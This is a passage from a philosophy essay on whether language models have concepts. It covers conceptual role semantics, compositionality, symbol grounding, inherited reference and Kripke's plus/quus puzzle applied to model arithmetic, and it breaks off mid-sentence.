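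Someone might believe that brown cows are dangerous but that brown things and cows are generally harmless. They will infer DANGEROUS from BROWN COW, so this inference is part of BROWN COW's role. But it doesn't seem to come from the role of BROWN or of COW. If contents are compositional and roles aren't, then contents can't be roles.

They make the same point about probabilities, which some theorists have used to define roles. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, with ten brown cows counted in both groups. In one world, the only dangerous things are nine of the brown cows. In another, the only dangerous things are nine white cows and nine brown bears. In both worlds, 0.9 percent of cows and 0.9 percent of brown things are dangerous. Yet 90 percent of brown cows are dangerous in the first world and none are in the second. So the percentages for cows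 and for brown things don't determine the percentage for brown cows.

Block replies that this leaves out most of the role. On the probabilistic theory, a thought's role includes how likely the thinker takes it to be given each other thought they could have. In the first world, a cow is very likely to be dangerous given that it is brown, and in the second it isn't, so the role of COW differs between the two worlds. If every inference counts, COW's role includes "dangerous if brown", and BROWN COW can get its connection to DANGEROUS from that. Block calls this "hyper-compositionality" and concludes that the brown cow argument is the complaint about holism restated.

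The hyper-compositionality in Block's reply does not explain how people understand new phrases. To know the whole role of "cow", a person would already have to know what follows from "brown cow". Block accepts that a holist needs a separate psychological theory of how people build representations of sentences from representations of words.

A less extreme reply is that only the privileged part of a role has to compose. The inference from BROWN COW to ANIMAL comes from COW and the inference to NOT GREEN comes from BROWN, while the inference to DANGEROUS rests on a belief about brown cows. Fodor and Lepore agree that this would solve the problem, but they think it brings back the analytic-synthetic distinction that Quine attacked. Compositionality supports the inference from BROWN COW to BROWN, because BROWN is one of its parts, but it doesn't explain why the inference to ANIMAL should count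 and the one to DANGEROUS shouldn't. It would also be circular to define content as a role in analytic inferences and then define analytic inferences as those that are valid because of their content. Boghossian answers that no serious theorist would do this. Theorists would instead pick out the inferences by a property that can be specified without mentioning meaning, such as being primitively compelling. This avoids the circularity only if some such property picks out the right inferences.

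Roles that include perception face a similar problem. Fodor imagines a species called the Night-Flying Bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognize in daylight and night-fliers at night, so knowing how to recognize each may not help anyone recognize the bird. The same problem arises for a model that takes photographs as input. A role theorist could leave recognition out of the part of the role that has to compose, but a concept like RED might then have little role left.

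The privileged part is no easier to find in language models. A network computes its state for "brown cow" from the two words and its weights. The weights contain both what it has learned about brown cows and what it has learned about the word "cow", and pretraining does not separate the two. This is not evidence that the network lacks the concept COW, because human brains may not separate them either.

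### The AND gate

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that role alone doesn't fix the content even of AND, the concept whose role is easiest to specify. They grant, for the sake of argument, that conceptual role semantics is right about logical words and that a model's inputs and outputs obey the introduction and elimination rules. They still deny that the model means AND, because the rules describe conjunction only if what fills the blanks P and Q can be true or false. In an AND gate, the blanks are filled only by voltages, which engineers label 0 and 1.

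Even if the gate's 0 and 1 did stand for truth values, the pattern wouldn't settle which operation the gate performs. Here are its four cases, read in two ways:

| Input A | Input B | Output | Reading 1 as true and 0 as false | Reading 0 as true and 1 as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
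| 1 | 1 | 1 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

A logic gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 computes AND if 1 stands for true. If 0 stands for true, the same gate computes OR, because its output is true unless both inputs are false. Swapping the labels for TRUE and FALSE in Church's encoding has the same effect.

A role theorist might object that the rules of inference contain more than the table does. They concern what a thinker accepts, and OR breaks the elimination rule for AND. But a similar swap is possible here. Suppose the state an observer takes for acceptance is really rejection. Someone who rejects P and rejects Q should also reject P OR Q, and someone who rejects P OR Q should reject each. These are the rules for AND with rejection in place of acceptance. So the rules pick out AND only if something else makes the state acceptance.

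The rest of the role, including its links to action, could settle which state is acceptance and which is rejection. If a helmsman accepts that a whale is ahead, he turns the wheel, and if he rejects it, he holds his course. An observer who read his acceptance as rejection would have to explain why he turns when he thinks there is no whale. A system that edits files or books flights gives an observer similar evidence. A network that only writes text gives less, because its "yes" is one more symbol that the observer could reinterpret.

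The swap is thus a problem for a theory that derives the content of AND from a few rules in isolation, but most role theorists would rather consider the whole system. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that nothing in the pattern requires the states to stand for anything at all. A role theorist will reply that the thoughts in the blanks get their contents from the roles of their own constituents, such as WHALE and MAMMAL. The question is then whether a large enough structure can fix content even though a small one can't.

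### Does a larger structure help?

The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for this idea in 1928, when he objected to Bertrand Russell's view that all we know of the physical world is its structure. Votsis sets out the theorem behind the objection in *Is Structure Not Enough*. For any collection of things, and any structure that requires exactly as many things as the collection contains, there are relations among those things that have that structure. So if we say only that the world has a certain structure, we say little more than how many things it contains.

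The theorem is true because, in mathematics, a relation is a set of pairs. WHALE implies both MAMMAL and SEA CREATURE, so one thing bears a relation to each of two others. Any three objects, such as a spoon, a coin and a key, can have this structure. We can define a relation that holds between the spoon and the coin and between the spoon and the key, and nowhere else. This relation has the right structure, though it isn't interesting. The same method works for three million objects.

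The objection applies to concepts if a concept's content is whatever fits into the right place in a structure. The structure of a person's thoughts about whales would fit whales, but it would also fit any other collection of the right size. The objection also applies to the claim that a network has our conceptual roles. A network computes an enormous number of activations, so if any relation counts, an observer can probably find our whole conceptual scheme in the network, and could probably find it in a bucket of sand as well.

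Adding detail to a conceptual role rules out rival assignments of content only once something has settled which relations count. For example, if the six distances between four points all differ, the points can be matched to a copy of themselves in only one way, because the match has to preserve distance. If any relation could stand in for distance, any four objects would fit.

Role theorists usually say that the relations that make up a role must be causal. One state of a brain or network has to bring about another across a range of circumstances, including some that never arise. This excludes the bucket of sand, since moving one grain doesn't reliably change the others in the way that learning about whales changes what someone thinks about mammals. Researchers can also test for such causal relations in a language model. But causes inside the network don't determine which things outside it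 the structure is about. To settle that, a theorist needs Harman's long-arm roles or Block's separate account of reference.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate the problem for text with an example they use against a different view. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a network trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same outputs. If that is possible, then nothing inside the network determines whether it learned English or English*.

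It is not obvious that such a community is possible. The speakers of English* would have to write "whales breathe air" and "the whale surfaced" as often as we do, and in the same contexts, while talking about something other than whales. Whatever they were talking about would have to behave in their world much as whales do in ours, or at least stand in a matching pattern of relations. A theorist who identifies content with short-arm role would then say that the two communities have the same concepts. On any other view, the example shows that a network trained on text needs more than short-arm role to have the concept WHALE rather than its English* counterpart.

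The other common reply is that brains face the same problem. A neuron fires or stays silent, and an observer could read a circuit of neurons as computing AND or OR just as easily as an electronic one. Saul Kripke's rule-following sceptic raises a similar doubt about what people mean by "plus". But people clearly do mean AND by "and", so being open to reinterpretation doesn't show that a system lacks content. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that models must lack concepts because their states allow many readings. However, it doesn't show that roles give people their concepts, so people might still have something that models lack.

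### Intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions help fix content. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they take her to be talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge what she said false, although it was true as her listeners understood it. So her intention must have helped determine what "bat" meant.

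Other sentences work the same way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. If a model produced these sentences without any intention, nothing would determine which reading was correct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any sound could mean anything and speakers have to pick out one set of conventions. A speaker who says "There is something in the boot" could be talking about footwear or, in Britain, the trunk of a car.

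They don't think speakers consciously form such intentions. The attitudes can be implicit, and on their account Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". They say a model's output has only "ersatz" meaning. If an ant happened to spell out Sita's sentence in the sand, a passer-by would read it as English by pretending that an English speaker had written it. People do the same with chatbots and often learn something true as a result.

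This premise is about words, so it can't show by itself that models lack concepts. Sita has the concept of a bat even when she says nothing. For models' concepts, what matters is why Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models lack the implicit attitudes. They give several reasons:

- The tokenizer cuts text into frequent strings, which often aren't units of meaning.
- "Bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment.
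- Networks of the same design can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing tells a network which kind of data its vectors encode.
- Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs would be about tokens.
- When Sita gives directions to New York University, she consults her beliefs about subway lines, whereas a model has only stored information about which tokens occur together.
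- A program picks each token partly at random, so a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

The claim about vectors is true only of the vector that enters the first layer, before attention adds context. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves can have a very different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. The point about the tokenizer has a similar weakness, since the letters of a printed word aren't units of meaning either, and readers still put them together.

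The point about proteins and brain scans concerns a design that many networks share, not the weights of a network trained on language. Brain tissue also handles very different kinds of signal. Inferring beliefs about tokens from a model's training is an example of the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner add that this inference ignores the later stages of training, which reward a model for more than predicting text.

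The contrast with Sita would be powerful if models had nothing like a memory of a place, but that is an empirical question, and a description of token prediction doesn't settle it. Inconsistent answers are a more serious concern, because a state that leads to "yes" on one occasion and "no" on the next may have no stable role. Still, the random choice of a token happens after the network has computed the probabilities, so it reveals little about the states that came before.

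Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on these reasons again when they discuss AND. They say that a model's "and" isn't a conjunction because the sentences on either side of it express no propositions, "as we have argued". Without that earlier argument, they have only the observation that AND's pattern also fits things that aren't thoughts, which role theorists can accept.

Their argument gives independent reasons to doubt that fluent output is enough for meaning, so it doesn't beg the question against someone who thinks it is, but it comes close to doing so against a role theorist. On their account, an implicit intention is a connection between a thought and behavior. A network might have one if it had one state for the animal and another for the equipment, and each led it to write "bat" on the right occasions. They would reply that these states aren't thoughts unless they already have content.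 But role theorists claim that roles give such states their content, so the lack of intentions can't be a separate reason for thinking that roles don't.

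## Whether roles must reach the world

A child learns the word "dog" around dogs, while a network trained on text receives only text. Many critics think this difference explains why people have concepts and language models don't. If they are right, a conceptual role gives a concept its content only if the role extends to the things the concept is about.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything in themselves, rather than only to the people who interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his best-known illustration, in which a learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of characters leads only to other strings, which lead to still more, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round.

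The learner's lack of a first language matters. Harnad allowed that a codebreaker might decipher the dictionary, but only because a codebreaker already has words that connect with things. The illustration also assumes that knowing what a word means includes knowing what it picks out. Someone who thinks a word's meaning lies in its links to other words would say that a learner who mastered every entry had learned a good deal.

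Unlike dictionary entries, a network's vectors are similar for words that people use in similar ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this helps, because a relation between two vectors doesn't connect either one to the world any more than a relation between two words does. They call the updated question the vector grounding problem: what, if anything, makes a network's vectors about dogs or uranium, whether or not anyone interprets them that way?

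The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on neighboring islands telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never seen a coconut, and intuitively it means nothing by "coconut".

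Rhee (2026) reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Bender and Koller define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Given these definitions, a system that receives only form has no direct access to meaning. Piantadosi and Hill reject this definition of meaning, so the story settles little for them.

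Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away, for example if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they suppose that nobody ever catches the octopus and ask whether its messages would then mean anything. This version is harder to refute because no performance could count against it. But the octopus is a poor stand-in for a network because it has senses and presumably some concepts of its own. Readers may therefore be judging that it has the wrong concepts rather than none.

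The objection is most convincing without the octopus, as a question about which of several possible subjects a text is about. English*, an imagined language with the same statistics as English but different meanings, raises this question. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of representations, and ask what makes one of them appropriate to our world and how anyone came to have it. They think at least part of the network must have a more direct connection to the world, unless anyone who has the appropriate network got it by a miraculous coincidence.

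### What text leaves out

Two formal results bear on what a system can learn from text. In 2021 William Merrill and colleagues considered a learner with unlimited text and an "oracle" that supplies some information about meaning. They asked whether it could work out which expressions have the same denotation, roughly the value or thing they stand for. According to Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages even this learner must fail, because no computation could recover all the equivalences.

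The languages in the proof are context-dependent, meaning one expression can have different values in different places, like the variable x in a computer program. A text-only learner can succeed in languages where every expression keeps the same value. The proof therefore shows that such a learner cannot succeed in some languages, but not that English is one of them. It also counts a learner as failing unless it gets every equivalence right.

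Cheng and Cotterell proved a different kind of limit, on how well a system can recover what a speaker meant. Their model has these premises:

- A speaker in some context C intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U.
- The context is everything except the current utterance, including the earlier conversation, and the listener shares it.
- Communication consists of a single message in one direction.
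- The system under study receives only U. It may convert U into any representation at all, such as a network's activations, and a decoder then guesses M from that representation.

The uncertainty that remains about M once U is known has two parts:

```
H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)
```

The first part is the ambiguity that would remain even for a listener who knew the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The second is what the context adds to the utterance. If the number of possible meanings, |M|, is finite, then the probability p of a correct guess has a ceiling:

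```
p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1)
```

H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is correct. Suppose a speaker has left out one of five pronouns, and nothing in the utterance favors any of them. H(M|U) is then log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If p is 0.2, H₂(p) is about 0.72, and the ceiling is 1 − (2.32 − 0.72)/2 = 0.2, which is what blind guessing achieves. More training can't raise the ceiling, because it can't add information to the utterance. A second theorem gives a similar limit for continuous meanings, such as shades of color, where a guess counts as correct if it is close enough.

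Cheng and Cotterell tested the first theorem on about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers can leave out a pronoun that the situation makes obvious, and about a fifth of these lines had one missing. They trained decoders to identify the pronoun from the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The theoretical limit on accuracy was about 93 percent. A simple rule of giving the pronoun if it was present and otherwise guessing "I" was right 85 percent of the time, and the decoders did little better.

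The limit is real, but it applies equally to a person who sees only one line of subtitles. In ordinary use, a language model also receives the earlier conversation, which is context under the theorem. Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on form without context learn "provably impoverished representations of intended meaning". This concerns what speakers intend on particular occasions. It doesn't follow that the system lacks the concept WHALE, since a person reading an isolated subtitle can know what "you" means without being able to tell whether the speaker has left it out.

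### Harman's long arm and Block's two factors

Long before language models, conceptual role theorists disagreed about whether a concept's role includes its relations to the world. Harman's long-arm roles include them (hence "nonsolipsistic" in his title), while Block left them to a separate theory of reference.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment shows the difference. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have drawn the same inferences about what each called "water". Yet most philosophers think the two were thinking about different liquids. For Harman, their concepts had different roles, because only one of the roles involved seeing and drinking water. For Block, their concepts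 referred to different liquids but had the same internal role, which explains why both went to the well when they were thirsty.

In Block's two-factor theory, role takes priority over reference and helps to fix it. He thought that a term's role determines which theory of reference is true of it. For example, if people using a name accept correction from those who know its bearer, its reference may depend on other people. If they used the name as shorthand for a description, it would refer to whatever fitted the description.

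A text-only model has at most an indirect long-arm role for WHALE. A sailor sees a whale and writes about it, the network trains on that text, and a reader later acts on the network's answer. It isn't clear whether a long-arm role can depend on other people's perception and action in this way. Some human concepts seem to, such as the concept of enriched uranium, which hardly anyone has handled. But people also have concepts such as RED that they apply by looking, and they can explain uranium partly in terms of metals they have seen. A text-only model's concepts of physical things would all be secondhand. AND would be much less affected, because its role has little to do with perception.

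Block's theory requires roles to include sensory input and behavior. Someone could count a model's incoming and outgoing tokens as its input and behavior, but the resulting roles would still differ from ours. The role of RED in a person includes what happens when they look at a tomato, and a text-only model has no counterpart to that. The difference is probably smaller for UNCLE or TUESDAY.

Current systems that take images and use tools fit both theories better. Suppose a shipping company gives such a system a camera on the bow and control of the ship's speed. When a whale spouts, the camera image activates the network's state for whales, and the system slows the ship. WHALE has much the same role for a helmsman. Harman could say that the whole system has a long-arm role for WHALE, and Block could say that it has both inputs and behavior. But if a separate program recognized the whale and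 sent the network the word "whale", only the whole system would have the long-arm role, and the network would still be working from text.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that there could be "pure thinkers", who think without any capacity to sense. A pure thinker might reason about mathematics. If such thinkers are possible, a model's lack of senses doesn't show that it can't think. But the grounding objection is about whether a model can think about things like whales, and it is less obvious that a pure thinker could do that. A text-only model has an advantage over a pure thinker here, because it has inputs, some of which exist because of whales.

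### Inherited reference

Saul Kripke and Putnam argued that a word can refer to something because of the word's history. Someone names a person or a kind of thing, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Later speakers need no contact with what was named and may even be wrong about it. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had found first. When they say that Peano discovered the axioms, they still refer to Peano and say something false about him.

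In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models. The words in the training text have a history of referring to things, so a model's words might refer to the same things if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. By the same reasoning, the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts, since it comes from the messages of castaways who have encountered them.

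But Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it is unclear whether models can do this. Millière and Buckner describe several answers. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build models to reproduce patterns of past usage, which keeps new uses in line with old ones. Pepp drops the requirement, pointing to involuntary reference and children's use of language, and argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass reference on. Borg thinks a model's words have their ordinary meanings by deference to the community, although the model lacks the "original intentionality" that agency and conscious understanding require.

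Inheritance does not easily explain new names, because no earlier speaker has used them for the same things. According to Millière and Buckner, Lederman and Mahowald regard models as a cultural technology for transmitting meaning, but noticed that models can also name things they have just made, such as parts of a picture drawn with keyboard characters. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has the intentions needed to name something if attributing them is the most workable way to explain what it does. Pepp suggests instead that a model might have a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind.

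Ambiguous words cause a different problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita overhears "A bat is stuck in the window" without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. She later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They accept that the earlier speaker's intention determines what her report means, but think such cases are rare. Sita was also repeating one speaker, whereas a model has learned "bat" from many people, some of whom meant the animal and some the equipment. Something therefore has to determine which chain a particular use belongs to. If the network has separate internal states for the two meanings, its state on that occasion could determine the chain.

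Mechanically repeating words may be enough for them to refer, even if whatever repeats them has no concepts. A photocopy of a page about Peano refers to Peano, but the photocopier doesn't think about him. If Pepp is right, a text-only model can write a sentence about whales without a camera or body, but this leaves open whether anything inside the model is about whales.

### A history of training

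Coelho Mollo and Millière do make a claim about internal states. They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system.
- Relational grounding connects it to other representations of the same kind, for example by inference.
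- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of knowledge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations only to more representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but maintains that the problem is still unsolved. Conceptual role semantics, at least in its short-arm form, offers only relational grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny even this, because an electronic AND gate has the right relations too.

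The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must stand in the right causal-informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

The second condition is needed because something can carry information without being able to misrepresent. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies or bees, and it would never be wrong. But if evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and it misrepresents when a bee triggers it.

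Language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. People write as they do partly because of what they have seen and done, so the text carries information about whales as well as about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to learning about enriched uranium by testimony. This causal link also offers an answer to the problem of English*. Two networks trained on English and English* might have identical weights, but their training texts would have different causes.

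The second condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, success means predicting the next token. A state that helped the network to predict "mammals" after "whales are" would succeed even if whales were fish, as long as the text called them mammals. So next-token prediction alone seems to select for information about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that feedback training changes this. People rank several answers to a question, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Truthfulness is usually one of the ranking criteria. If raters prefer "whales breathe air" to "whales have gills" because it is true, training will favor states that lead to the true answer, and those states acquire the function of carrying information about whales. The model needn't be very accurate, since a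 state can have this function and fail to perform it.

One worry is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them wrongly believed that whales have gills, the training would favor states that led to the wrong answer, which suggests that its target was the raters' opinions rather than the truth. A similar question arises for the frog, because evolution might have selected for detecting flies or for detecting small dark moving things. The developers may have cared about raters' opinions only as a guide to the truth, but the selection itself depended on the rankings. Training on problems whose answers a program can check avoids relying on raters, but many of these problems are about mathematics or code rather than things like whales.

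The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that feedback training is an odd place to locate the difference between having content and lacking it, because it is a fairly marginal stage of training and isn't what makes the models impressive. But a frog's fly detector has content without being impressive. A more serious difficulty is that raters can't have asked about everything, so a model's state for an obscure beetle may have survived feedback training without being selected for anything to do with beetles.

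Prediction alone might sometimes be enough. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the board because this helps it predict. They consider this most plausible in domains with strict formal rules, which ordinary text about whales lacks.

### Cameras and robots

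If these two conditions are what matters, having eyes or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that it is not sufficient. Implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trains on the recordings by predicting the next few seconds from what came before. Its states for words would have rich links to its states for sights, sounds and movements. But like a language model, it would still be learning from a record of other people's contact with the world, although its data would contain far more information.

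Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to real systems. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match photographs with captions. They see nothing in this training that would give its states a function concerning the things in the photographs. In SayCan, a robot project from 2022, a language model turned requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a separate controller moved the robot. Developers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's states were about.

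The verdict on CLIP is open to doubt. If training a model to predict moves can select for states that track the game board, then training CLIP to match pictures of whales with captions about whales might select for states that track whales, since that would be an efficient way to match them. It is hard to see why only the first objective could select for states that track something outside the training data.

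Other systems clearly do better. In a 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, an agent explored a virtual room, looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names in sentences such as "This is a dax". Training then rewarded it for following instructions such as "pick up a dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that its states referred to the virtual objects. They say something similar in their blog post about recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language, body positions and actions together. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully.

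Harman's theory and this one therefore disagree about the ship with a camera. On Harman's theory, if the company connected a finished model to the camera and the engine, the system would acquire a long-arm role for WHALE as soon as it started to slow down for whales. On the other theory, the connection would not give the network's states any new referents, because training did not select those states for helping to avoid whales.

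### Rescue or replacement

These accounts don't support a theory on which internal role is enough. They allow two networks with the same weights, and therefore the same internal roles, to differ in content because their histories differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière build history into their account of content, so a network that acquired its weights by chance would have no reference, however well it answered questions about whales. Harman might count the causal chain from whales to text as part of a long-arm role. But the reason training preserved a state isn't part of what the state does, so selection history isn't part of any role, even a long-arm one.

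Block's theory is a better fit, because a history of use or of training could supply its second factor. Whether this rescues conceptual role semantics depends on what role still explains. It explains almost nothing on Pepp's account of words, but it explains at least one thing about concepts that history can't. A concept has to be able to recur in many thoughts and contribute to inferences, which depends on its role. Neurons in the visual cortex represent edges, and evolution presumably selected them for this, but nobody thinks that those neurons give an animal the concept EDGE.

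This also suggests an answer to Havlík, who asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some internal states are about the world, and deny that this is enough for understanding. If Block is right, such states would still be one of the two things a model needs to have the concept WHALE.

A state's conceptual role may also help determine which content it has. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might categorize the world in an "alien" way, because the model learned under pressures very different from ours. A state that carries information about whales might also carry information about large sea creatures generally, or about whatever people write about in a certain tone. The state's history may not settle which of these it represents. If the model infers that the thing breathes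 air, gives milk and isn't a shark, that favors WHALE, though it still doesn't explain how the state came to be about anything.

Rhee tries to connect the two sides more closely. He thinks that "hooking onto" the world is too simple a picture of reference, because it suggests a line between one word and one thing. He replaces it with a "referential profile", which includes the descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and habits of correction through which speakers converge on what they are talking about. A chain of use may explain how "Paris" is connected to a city in France and another in Texas, but it doesn't explain how a speaker or a network draws on the right associations in a given conversation. According to Rhee, training turns the traces of human profiles in text into stable relations among a network's weights and activations, which let it draw on those associations.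 A model would then inherit reference through relations among its representations, so those relations would not be an alternative to reference.

This account gives role a part in determining reference, and it is more plausible than one on which a chain of copying alone determines it. But Rhee agrees that the grounding still comes from human practice, and he claims only derivative reference for models. He also moves rather quickly from how people recognize reference to what reference is. Nobody can inspect another speaker's private link to Paris, and people judge whether the speaker refers to it by how the speaker draws distinctions, answers questions and accepts corrections. This behavior could be merely a sign of reference, though. It would be part of reference itself only if meaning something by a word consists at least partly in being answerable to other people for how one uses it.

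## Whether a conceptual role is a matter of norms

The central idea of inferentialism is that people are answerable to one another for how they use words. Poibeau notes in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model could refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims, so successful reference doesn't settle whether the model is accountable for what it claims. Inferentialists agree with other role theorists that WHALE has its content because of its connections to MAMMAL, LUNGS and other concepts. But they think these connections consist of what a thinker ought to infer, and many doubt that a language model ought to infer anything.

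Their argument begins with the fact that thinkers make mistakes. A disposition is a fact about what a thinker will do in certain circumstances. If a tired bookkeeper tends to answer "15" to 7 + 9, that tendency is one of the bookkeeper's dispositions, just as the tendencies to answer correctly are. The concept of addition settles that the answer should be 16, but nothing in a list of the bookkeeper's dispositions would mark 15 as wrong.

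### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke developed this point in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quus:

```
x quus y = x + y   if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5       otherwise
```

If the sceptic is right, you should have answered 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so none of your past sums shows which one you meant. The sceptic is asking what makes it true that your word "plus" stands for addition, and accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125.

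Any rule you use to explain "plus" needs an interpretation too. Suppose you say that you learned to add by combining two heaps and counting the result. The sceptic can reply that by "count" you meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5.

Kripke rejects the view that you meant addition because you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. He objects that dispositions don't cover every sum, because some numbers are so long that nobody would live to add them. People are also disposed to make mistakes. And even if you would have said 125, this doesn't show that you should have.

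The same problem arises for a model that adds correctly on every test. Suppose researchers test the model on every pair of whole numbers below 1,000, and it gets all million sums right. A function that matches addition when both numbers are below 1,000 and otherwise gives 5 also fits these results. Testing every pair below 10,000 takes a hundred million sums and rules that function out, but not one that first departs from addition at 10,000. Suppose instead that the model answers 6,812 to 1,234 + 5,678, when the sum is 6,912. An observer could say that it was adding and failed to carry a 1, or that it correctly computed another function whose value here is 6,812, and the model's dispositions fit both descriptions.

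Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested models on sums with longer numbers than any in their training. The models were nearly perfect up to the length they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. The researchers also tried six methods from earlier work for preventing this. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse.

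Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of tests doesn't establish that a model has learned a rule, and they say that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse on longer numbers. But Kripke's argument doesn't predict anything about performance, since it applies equally to a person who never makes a mistake. The answers of a model that could add thousand-digit numbers would still fit endlessly many functions like quus. The collapse is better evidence that training simply produced a procedure tied to the number lengths it covered. A deployed chatbot can often avoid the problem by writing a short program to do the sum.

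Researchers could also look inside the network for the steps of column addition. Kripke considered a similar reply about machines. A calculator's gears can wear out or slip, so something has to determine which of its movements are malfunctions. For a calculator, the designer's intentions determine this, but no designer chose a network's weights to carry out addition. Kripke also thought it doesn't help that plus is simpler than quus, because simplicity can guide a choice between hypotheses only if there is already some fact for them to be about.

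Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that no fact about a single person makes 125 correct. People say that someone means addition by "plus" if that person's answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct the answers that don't. Barman and colleagues point out that a person can still be corrected in this way, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. That is true of benchmarks, but chatbots also have users who dispute their answers.

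One can accept that meaning and norms go together without thinking that norms produce meaning. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) suggests that the norms come from meaning. On this view, 125 is the right answer to "68 plus 57" because "plus" means addition, and whatever gave the word that meaning also settled what counts as a mistake. Inferentialists, however, need meaning to come from the norms.

### Brandom's account

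Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) explains conceptual content in terms of people's practices of correcting one another. Brandom starts from Sellars's idea that calling something knowledge places it in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

The basic moves in this space are material inferences, which are good because of their content, not their form. *Elenchus* (2026) gives the example of inferring from "it is raining" that the streets will be wet. Brandom thinks people first treat this inference as good, and the word "if" then lets them say that it is. Adding the premise "if it rains, the streets will be wet" would make the argument valid by its form, but he thinks this gets the order backward.

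Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, illustrate the normative part of the view with a claim about copper. Someone who claims that an object is wholly made of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and ought to deny that it is wholly made of aluminium. The object can't be wholly copper and wholly aluminium, but a person can easily say that it is both, even though they ought not to.

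Brandom describes conversation with four terms:

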